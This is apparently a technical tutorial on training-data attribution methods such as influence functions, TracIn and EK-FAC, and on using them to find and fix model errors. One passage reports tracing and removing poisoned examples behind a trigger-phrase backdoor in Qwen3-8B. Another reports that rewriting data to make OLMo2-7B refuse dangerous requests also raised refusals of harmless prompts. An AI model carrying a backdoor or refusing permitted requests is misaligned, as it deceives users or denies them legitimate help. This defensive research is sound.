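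$$F(\sigma)=\frac{1-e^{-\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma}.$$

TracIn replaces this with $\eta K$, which assumes no fading, and influence functions replace it with $1/\sigma$, which assumes infinitely long training. The next table gives all three values for the earlier two-parameter model, with curvatures of 1 and 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.1. Each cell lists the steep direction first, then the flat one.

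| Training steps | Push that survives | TracIn | Influence function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 and 1.0 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 100 |
| 100 | 1.0 and 9.5 | 10 and 10 | 1 and 100 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 and 100 | 1,000 and 1,000 | 1 and 100 |

Only the ratio within a cell affects the ranking. After 10 steps, TracIn's ratio is nearly right, while the influence function overrates the flat direction by a factor of about 60. After 100 steps, the influence function still overrates it by a factor of about ten, and TracIn underrates it by about as much. After 10,000 steps, the influence function's ratio is correct.

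Setting the damping to $1/(\eta K)$ is a simple way to correct influence functions on an unfinished network, and it gives nearly the same values as $F$. After 100 steps this damping is 0.1, and the damped scores are 0.9 and 9.1. Real curvature changes during training, which SOURCE handles by splitting the run into segments. But even the one-segment version gives a reasoned starting value for the damping, which people otherwise have to tune by hand.

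In Kreer and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison, their Bayesian method and EK-FAC consistently predicted the results of retraining better than TRAK and the gradient dot product did, although TRAK normally averages over many models and here had only one. On Pythia-14M, the linear datamodeling scores were 0.221 for EK-FAC, 0.198 for the gradient dot product and 0.110 for the Bayesian method, even after a wide search for good settings. The standard deviations were all above 0.1, so EK-FAC's lead over the gradient dot product is weak evidence that it is more accurate.

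The CIFAR-10 scores also varied a lot between repetitions with different random seeds. Kreer and colleagues suggest that either the score is an unreliable test or influence functions in general do not capture the true effect of individual examples. Their design may also have contributed. The model whose predictions they attributed had trained for eight passes, but the retrained models had trained for only one. Their formula also computes the correlation across test images for each subset, not across subsets for each test image. Some images have a high loss whichever subset the model sees, so a method can score well partly by identifying difficult images.

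Another small benchmark supports correcting for curvature. When Nautival trained a small language model from scratch, K-FAC statistics raised the linear datamodeling score, which measures how well a method predicts the effects of retraining, from 0.586 to 0.641. On a larger model that classified the sentiment of film reviews, training noise was too strong for any method to stand out. Correcting for curvature improved predictions of retraining, but when Nautival planted harmful examples and wrong labels, gradient attribution found them no better than embedding similarity or the length of each example's gradient.

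### Language models

The choice of behaviour measure matters more for language models, because one answer contains many words and only a few of them may be wrong. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* reports a test of Qwen3-8B on science questions with wrong answers or mismatched explanations. Scores based on the answer found the wrong answers with an average precision of 0.64 to 0.94, depending on the method, while scores based on the explanation found almost none of them. The explanation-based scores did better at finding the mismatched explanations.

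The researchers also ran a removal test on the model described earlier that had learned to answer wrongly when a trigger phrase appeared in a certain context. Before the removal, it answered 81% of such questions wrongly. TracIn, applied to the logit of the answer, ranked 84% of the 500 harmful training examples among its top 500. Retraining without those top 500 cut the error rate to 5%, as low as retraining without all the harmful examples. TRAK and the gradient dot product each found about a fifth of the harmful examples, and retraining without either method's top 500 left the error rate around 80%.

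This is unusually direct evidence that a ranking found the cause of an error. However, the result depended on the queries containing the trigger. When they did not, no combination of method and measure had an average precision above 0.31. The advantage also did not hold on Llama-3.1-8B, where embedding similarity did better than TracIn (0.626 against 0.464).

In their experiment on grammatical patterns and facts, Sindlinger and colleagues studied what language models learn during pretraining on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They kept only the queries that the full model got right and the model trained without the relevant sentences got wrong. For each query, they then counted how many of the top ten training sentences contained the pattern or fact.

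K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns, and TrackStar, which corrects for curvature using compressed gradients, did best on facts. Gradient similarity without a curvature correction was the weakest throughout. Results varied more between patterns than between methods. Up to 86% of the top sentences contained the pattern for phrases such as "there are few cars", but at most 30% did for reflexive pronouns, as in "the boy hurt himself". For facts, the best result was 35%.

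BM25, a plain word-matching formula, found reflexive pronouns perfectly, which is unsurprising because the pattern consists of a few particular words and the test compared "himself" with "herself". It matched the best influence method on one other pattern and did worse on the rest. Akyürek and colleagues found in their 2022 study of fact tracing that the same kind of word matching beat TracIn on real facts. TrackStar's developers also found in 2025 that BM25 was better than their own method at retrieving passages that state a fact.

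These comparisons assume that the right answer is a sentence containing the fact or pattern, but a model can learn from other sentences too. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" may help it learn to write "himself". In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences for facts mentioned only one of the two names involved, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. Some of the sentences counted as misses may have influenced the model, since removing the sentences that supported facts lowered accuracy on those facts by only about three points. Others look like artefacts, such as the verbless fragments, like a place name and a date, that made up about a fifth of the top results. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these fragments to scaling all gradients to the same length.

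### Choosing a method

Different methods win on different benchmarks partly because the benchmarks test different abilities. Finding wrong labels mostly requires recognising training examples that conflict with the rest of the data, and checkpoints from before the network memorised those examples help a great deal. Predicting the effect of retraining requires estimating how the other examples would counteract the change, and the Hessian adds this information. Finding the sentence that states a fact is largely a search problem, so word matching does well.

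It therefore makes sense to choose a method by how its results will be used. If a person will review suspicious examples and correct their labels, TracIn is a good first choice, provided checkpoints were saved during training. Its results depended heavily on the behaviour measure, so it is worth computing the scores with both the loss and the true-class logit, which adds only one gradient per checkpoint for each query. If the plan is to delete examples and retrain, there is better evidence for using an influence function with an accurate solver when the network was trained close to convergence. SOURCE is the better option for a network that stopped training early or went through several stages of training, if there is enough compute for several times the work.

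Often only the final model is available. Its embeddings and gradients quickly give a first list of candidate training examples, but memorised examples may be missing from it. If nothing on the list is plausible, it may be worth repeating part of the training to recover earlier checkpoints.

The benchmark results changed so much between ResNet-18 and VGG-19, and between Qwen and Llama, that they can't show which method will work best on a new model. A pilot test requires one extra training run. The tester plants a few hundred errors of the suspected kind in the training data, trains the model, and picks some of the resulting mistakes as queries. The tester then compares the candidate methods with simple baselines, such as each training example's loss, the length of its gradient and, for text, a word search. If a baseline finds the planted errors just as well, there is little reason to compute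 an inverse Hessian.

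## Confirming the cause and correcting the error

For a real error, the top-ranked training examples are only possible causes. Someone has to work out what they have in common, change the data to test that explanation, and check that the fix does not cause new errors.

### Reading a ranked list

It helps to list the query's nearest neighbours, its most harmful training examples and its most helpful ones side by side, each with its recorded label. A feature that a dozen of the top examples share is better evidence than one striking example. The table describes how these lists tend to look for five common causes. These patterns are based on how the scores work and on individual cases, so a match is only a hypothesis about the cause.

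| Cause | Nearest neighbours | Harmful examples | Helpful examples | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Similar content, some with labels a person would reject | Belong to the query's true class but carry another label | Correctly labelled members of the true class | Several people relabel the suspects without seeing the recorded labels |
| Overlapping classes | Both labels, all defensible | Members of the predicted class that could pass for the true class | Borderline members of the true class | The same, but the people disagree with one another |
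| Missing coverage | Unusually distant | Ordinary members of other classes with little in common | Few, and unlike the query | Add examples like the query and retrain |
| Domain mismatch | Distant, or similar in style but not in content | Often share the query's style or background | True class, but in a different style | Compare error rates between sources, or convert the query to the training style |
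| Shortcut feature | Share an irrelevant feature with the query | Link that feature with a class | Break the link | Change only that feature in the query |

Mislabeled training examples that cause a wrong prediction need not resemble the query. Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, flipped the labels of 1,000 of the 9,632 training texts for a hate speech classifier. The classifier then marked the harmless sentence "We will never forget their heroism" as hate. Correcting the label of one training text, "TRUTH NO LIE", fixed the prediction. The two texts share no words and little meaning, although the paper describes such texts as closely resembling the query. Someone looking only for similar texts would probably have missed this one.

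Missing coverage and domain mismatch can both leave the query far from its neighbours. One can judge whether it is far by comparing its distance to the tenth neighbour with the same distance for held-out examples that the model classifies correctly. Missing coverage usually affects one kind of input, such as the children in the hospital data, while domain mismatch tends to affect many classes of input from a new source, such as x-rays from a different scanner.

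### Testing for a shortcut feature

Any two examples share many features, so a person reading a ranking can easily see a shortcut where there is none. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, replaced visual inspection with a measurement. They fine-tuned BERT on 10,000 sentence pairs to decide whether the first sentence implies the second. They suspected that the model relied on *lexical overlap*, the share of the second sentence's words that also occur in the first.

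One of their queries was about a secretary encouraging a manager. The most influential training pairs had nothing to do with offices, and one consisted of the same sentence twice, "Because you're having fun". But all of them had high overlap. To measure this, Han and colleagues fitted a quadratic curve to the overlap $o_j$ of each training pair as a function of its standardised influence score $s_j$:

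$$o_j\approx a+b\,s_j+c\,s_j^2.$$

A positive $c$ means overlap is higher at both ends of the ranking than in the middle. Both ends matter because an overlapping pair can push the prediction either way, depending on the pair's label.

$c$ averaged about 0.0033 on 30 pairs from HANS, a test set in which every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, and 0.00065 on 50 ordinary pairs. When Han and colleagues added a negation to the second sentence of HANS pairs, the coefficient for overlap fell from 0.00305 to 0.00053, while the coefficient for negation rose from −0.00113 to 0.00027.

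Han and colleagues call this pattern a necessary but not sufficient sign that the model used the feature. In their results, $c$ was almost the same whether BERT predicted that the first sentence implied the second (0.00328) or that it did not (0.00330), so the coefficient cannot identify the errors that overlap caused. A more direct test is to edit the query, as Papernot and McDaniel did when they cropped out the ball. Here one could replace words in the second sentence with synonyms, which lowers the overlap but keeps the meaning, and see whether the prediction changes.

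### Grouping errors that share influential data

A model may make hundreds of errors with only a few causes. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, present InfEmbed, a method that groups test examples by the training data that influenced them. In principle, one could list the influence of every training example on each test example and group test examples with similar lists. These lists are as long as the training set, so InfEmbed uses a shorter vector,

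$$\mu(z)=\Lambda^{-1/2}M^\top\nabla L(z),$$

where the columns of $M$ are 100 directions in parameter space, and the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ holds the curvature of the training loss along each. The dot product $\mu(z_j)\cdot\mu(z)$ is then an approximate influence score. If two test examples $z$ and $z'$ have similar vectors, their full lists of influence scores must be similar too, because

$$\sum_j\big[\mu(z_j)\cdot(\mu(z)-\mu(z'))\big]^2\le\Big(\sum_j\lVert\mu(z_j)\rVert^2\Big)\lVert\mu(z)-\mu(z')\rVert^2 .$$

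InfEmbed groups the test examples with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. A variant keeps splitting groups until it finds ones that are large enough and have low enough accuracy. To trace a group's errors, one adds up its members' vectors and finds the training examples whose dot product with the sum is most negative, because these are the most harmful to the group as a whole.

Wang and colleagues tested InfEmbed on 1,235 models with planted faults: a class made rare, a misleading correlation or wrong labels. They measured what share of the top ten examples in a discovered group belonged to the group the fault affected. On photographs, InfEmbed scored 0.65 for rare classes, 0.55 for misleading correlations and 0.67 for wrong labels, compared with 0.40, 0.45 and 0.60 for Domino, the best earlier method. It also scored higher on medical images and time series, except for wrong labels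 in time series (0.81 against 0.90). On a second benchmark, it found 91% of the planted weaknesses, compared with 85% for the best alternative, but its false discovery rate was about twice as high (0.15 against 0.07).

On real data, the groups were easier to interpret than single errors. An ImageNet model often classified sidewinders as horned vipers, and the most harmful training images for that group were horned vipers, which suggests that the two classes overlap. Another group mixed vine snakes with analogue clocks. Its most harmful images came from several classes, but all showed a clock hand, which looks a little like a thin snake.

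A BERT model that sorted news stories by topic made 475 errors, and nine groups contained more than 90% of them. In one group, the model had classified 45 business stories as world news, perhaps because they mentioned countries. In another, it had classified stories labelled "science and technology", including one about Intel's profits, as business. Wang and colleagues suspect that the labels in this group are wrong, but a story like the Intel one fits both classes. Distinguishing wrong labels from ambiguous stories would require blind relabelling.

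Harmful training examples can come from the query's own class. Wang and colleagues planted a shortcut by adding a mark, such as a tag or a stripe, to every training x-ray from one age group, and left the test x-rays unmarked. The model failed on unmarked x-rays from that age group, and about 80% of the most harmful training examples were marked x-rays from the same group. The model had probably learned from them to identify the age group by the mark instead of the bones. The query lacks the mark, so looking only for features it shares with the harmful examples would miss the cause.

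InfEmbed can find only the kinds of error that occur in the test set.

### Confirming the cause by retraining

To confirm that the suspects contributed to an error, one can proceed as follows:

1. Retrain on the unchanged data with several random seeds and record the query's margin each time. If most of these models classify the query correctly, the error was largely due to chance.
2. Choose the suspects before looking at any further results.
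3. Using the same seeds, retrain without the suspects, or with their labels corrected.
4. Using the same seeds, retrain without equally many random examples that have the same mix of labels. If step 3 changed labels, change the random examples' labels in the same way instead.
5. Compare the query's margin between the conditions. Then compare accuracy on similar queries, on each class and on the whole test set.

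Han and colleagues ran a similar test on BERT with five seeds, removing a tenth of the training data each time. They ranked examples by their effect on the label the model had predicted. The table gives the average percentage-point change in the model's confidence in that label.

| Removed examples | Sentiment | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Most supportive of the prediction | −6.00 | −11.62 |
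| Most opposed to it | +0.17 | +2.01 |
| Least influential | −1.30 | +1.01 |
| Random | −1.67 | +0.13 |

With two classes, the examples that support a wrong prediction are the harmful ones, so the first row is the relevant one for correcting errors. Removing these examples had a much larger effect than removing random ones. But a fall of 6 points would correct only errors in which the model was barely confident, and a tenth of the training data is a lot to delete.

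A few seeds may not be enough to detect a small effect. Suppose the query's margin has a standard deviation of 1 between seeds, and removing the suspects raises it by 0.5. With five independent runs per condition, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2/5}$, or 0.63, which is too large to detect the effect reliably. Lowering the standard error to 0.25 takes 32 runs per condition. Using the same seeds in each condition can reduce the number of runs needed if the paired runs stay similar.

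The random examples need the same mix of labels because removing many examples from one class also makes that class rarer. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* describes this side effect in a dataset about chemicals and diseases labelled by automatic rules. Each rule assigned only one label, so removing all the texts a rule had labelled changed the class balance. Performance improved on one class and fell on the other.

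If removing the suspects corrects the prediction on the query and removing random examples does not, the suspects contributed to the error, but they may not be the only cause. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, point out that removing any one of several different sets of examples can be enough to change the same prediction. A negative result is harder to interpret because near-copies of the suspects may remain in the training data.

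### Why a group's effect differs from the sum of its members' scores

Influence functions predict the effect of removing a group by adding up its members' scores. But each removal also changes how strongly the remaining examples constrain the model. In the earlier example with four training points, removing the mislabelled point 3 raises the query's output from −1/3 to 1/9. Removing point 2 alone changes nothing, but removing both points raises the output to 1/2. Once point 3 is gone, the model no longer fits point 2 exactly, so point 2 starts to lower the query's output.

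A more accurate estimate subtracts the removed group's share of the Hessian, $H_S$, before inverting:

$$\underbrace{g^\top H^{-1}\sum_{j\in S}g_j}_{\text{sum of influence scores}}\qquad\text{becomes}\qquad g^\top(H-H_S)^{-1}\sum_{j\in S}g_j .$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the behaviour measure, and $H$ is the Hessian of the summed loss. If the group consists of $m$ identical copies of an example with leverage $h$, the second expression equals the first divided by $1-mh$. With a leverage of 0.1, the divisor is 0.9 for one copy, 0.5 for five and 0.1 for nine. Removing nine copies together therefore has 81 times the effect of removing one.

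Summed scores can still rank groups well. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* tested 1,700 groups on each of five datasets, using logistic regression and removing 0.25% to 25% of the training data. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects ranged from 0.89 to 0.99. The predictions were usually too small, except for groups whose removal lowered the query's loss.

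Those exceptions are the harmful groups that someone correcting an error would remove. The loss flattens as a prediction improves, which probably offsets some of the underestimation. In the paper's measurements of the model's output instead of the loss, the predicted effects were generally too small for all kinds of groups, so a logit or margin may be easier to interpret here.

The correlations are not always high. The paper includes examples with artificial data in which a group's summed scores and the more accurate estimate have opposite signs. It also does not establish whether its findings hold for neural networks.

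### How many examples it takes to change a prediction

Yang, Jain and Wallace looked for the smallest set of training examples whose removal would change a prediction. Their method estimates how much removing each example would change the predicted probability, sorts the examples by this effect, and adds up the effects until their total would move the probability across the decision threshold. An improved version estimates the model's parameters after the removal and searches for a smaller set within the first one. Yang, Xu and Yu later adapted the basic method to relabelling.

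Both papers used logistic regression to sort texts into two classes. The table gives results for the models that used word counts as features. "Set found" is the share of test texts for which the method returned a set, and "changed" is the share whose prediction changed after retraining.

| Task | Removal: set found | Removal: changed | Relabelling: set found | Relabelling: changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
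| Film reviews | 78% | 78% | 100% | 72% |
| Essay grades | 12% | 11% | 77% | 40% |
| Hate speech | 67% | 60% | 99% | 87% |
| Tweets | 99% | 91% | 100% | 75% |

When the removal method found a set of training examples, retraining without them usually flipped the prediction. The relabelling method found sets for more texts, but more of these sets failed to flip the prediction after retraining, perhaps because the estimate is less accurate for such large changes to the model. In the relabelling paper, retraining confirmed the flip for between 39% and 87% of test examples, depending on the dataset and features. These results are weaker than the abstract's claim that relabelling fewer than 2% of the training examples can always flip a prediction.

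With word counts as features, removal sets averaged between 134 and 415 texts, but some were much smaller. In one case, the model had misclassified a favourable review of a film about sex, drugs and show tunes. Removing one negative review that also mentioned sex and drugs from the training data corrected the prediction. Yang and colleagues suggest that people could use such sets to contest automated decisions. They also found that removing a small set could change some predictions even when the model was confident, so the size of the set provides information that the predicted probability does not.

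Relabelling needs fewer examples than removal. On unaltered training data, relabelling took an average of 67 loan records, compared with 440 for removal. The averages were 139 and 637 for film reviews, and 49 and 412 for hate speech.

A small set of training examples that changes the prediction may contain many correctly labeled ones. Yang, Xu and Yu flipped 30% of the training labels and looked for sets that would correct the resulting errors. In the average set, 87% of the examples had wrong labels for hate speech, but only about 34% did for loans, little better than random selection. The method reaches the desired prediction partly by giving correctly labeled examples wrong labels, so someone has to check each label before changing it.

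Comparing the sets across errors can still show that wrong labels are concentrated in one group of people. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues added an arbitrary tag, X or Y, to each loan record and relabeled 90% of the reliable borrowers tagged X as defaulters. The relabeled records made up an average of 60% of the sets for misclassified borrowers tagged X, compared with 23% for those tagged Y.

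### Deletion, relabelling and fine-tuning

The best repair depends on the cause. Wrong labels need correcting, while gaps and domain mismatches need new examples. A shortcut needs examples that break the link, such as unmarked x-rays from the age group whose images all carried a mark. If classes overlap, clarifying the labelling rules or accepting more than one answer may work better. Deletion makes sense for unusable examples, but it also removes whatever else the model learned from them.

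Programs can also relabel examples. Yang, Xu and Yu describe a method by Shuming Kong and colleagues that uses influence estimates to find and relabel noisy training examples, and they note that it improved performance on test data. This kind of relabelling aims to improve the whole model, which is safer than changing labels until one prediction comes out right.

When retraining takes too much computation, one can fine-tune the existing model on influential examples. Guo and colleagues took a small batch of validation examples, found the training examples most helpful for them, trained on those for a few steps and repeated the process. For a model that classifies sentence pairs, this raised accuracy on HANS by more than 5.8%, about 2.5% more than fine-tuning directly on the validation examples. Choosing helpful examples from new data instead raised accuracy by 5.9% on HANS and 2.7% on ANLI,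 another difficult test set.

The method is less useful when the validation batch does not represent the errors. On Amazon reviews from a different distribution, fine-tuning on helpful examples made little difference. Guo and colleagues suspect that the validation examples were unrepresentative, because training on them directly did not help either. On the HANS pairs designed to test lexical overlap, the loss fell but accuracy did not improve.

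Schioppa and colleagues corrected one prediction at a time, with at most 50 steps of fine-tuning, because influence fades over longer training. In one method, they relabelled the 50 training examples that most supported the wrong prediction with the query's true label. In the other, they trained on the 50 examples that most opposed the prediction, leaving their labels unchanged. As a control, they relabelled random examples from the predicted class.

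For BERT on film reviews, relabelling the supporting examples and training on the opposing examples both corrected far more errors than the control. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, relabelling raised the success rate by only 2% on average and needed 6% fewer steps. Training on the opposing examples was ineffective because only 54% of them had the query's true label. With ten classes, an example can oppose the wrong prediction "dog" without supporting the true label "cat".

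Relabelling every supporting example can teach the model something false. If a correctly labelled photograph of a dog contributed to the model misclassifying a cat as a dog, this method relabels the dog as a cat. Schioppa and colleagues checked for damage by counting how many predictions on 50 held-out examples stayed the same. This would reveal widespread damage, but if a correction changed 2% of all predictions, there would be about a 36% chance that none of the 50 changed.

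### Rewriting influential examples for language models

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of changing the same influential training examples. They fine-tuned four language models on 64,000 instruction-response pairs and wanted the models to decline questions that have no known answer or rest on a false premise. Using influence functions with EK-FAC, they selected the 1,600 training examples that most encouraged this behaviour and the 1,600 that most discouraged it. They then retrained the models after deleting one of these sets, doubling its weight, or replacing its responses with refusals.

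Deletion and extra weight did no better than the same changes to random examples, and sometimes had the opposite of the predicted effect. Changing the size of the weight did not help. Rewriting had a much larger effect. Each cell in the table gives recall, the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined, then precision, the share of declined questions that were unanswerable.

| Model | Unchanged data | Random examples rewritten | Helpful examples rewritten | Harmful examples rewritten |
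|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 0.35, 0.66 | 0.39, 0.66 | 0.43, 0.63 | 0.49, 0.62 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.48, 0.75 | 0.48, 0.67 | 0.56, 0.69 | 0.63, 0.64 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.42, 0.73 | 0.47, 0.72 | 0.63, 0.66 | 0.49, 0.72 |
| OLMo2-7B | 0.47, 0.77 | 0.50, 0.73 | 0.60, 0.71 | 0.63, 0.68 |

Most gains in recall came with some loss of precision, because the models also declined more questions they could have answered. The side effect was worse when Luo and colleagues used the same approach to make OLMo2-7B refuse dangerous requests. Rewriting the helpful examples raised the model's score on one set of harmful prompts from 0.79 to 0.88, but lowered its score on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous, from 0.52 to 0.25. Rewriting random examples instead gave an XSTest score of 0.50.

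These results support using influence scores to choose which examples to rewrite. On OLMo2-1B, rewriting the examples chosen this way had larger and more lasting effects than rewriting those chosen by TRAK, gradient dot products or gradient cosine. A ranking computed on OLMo2-1B also generally worked better than random selection on the other three models, so a small model may be enough for choosing the examples.

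Results from rewriting training examples are weaker evidence that the original examples caused the behaviour. Luo and colleagues point out that rewriting changes an example's gradient, so it does not test what the influence function predicted. Deletion tests that prediction more directly, but deleting the selected examples had no reliable advantage over deleting random ones. Rewriting an example can therefore help correct an error even if removing the example would not have prevented it.
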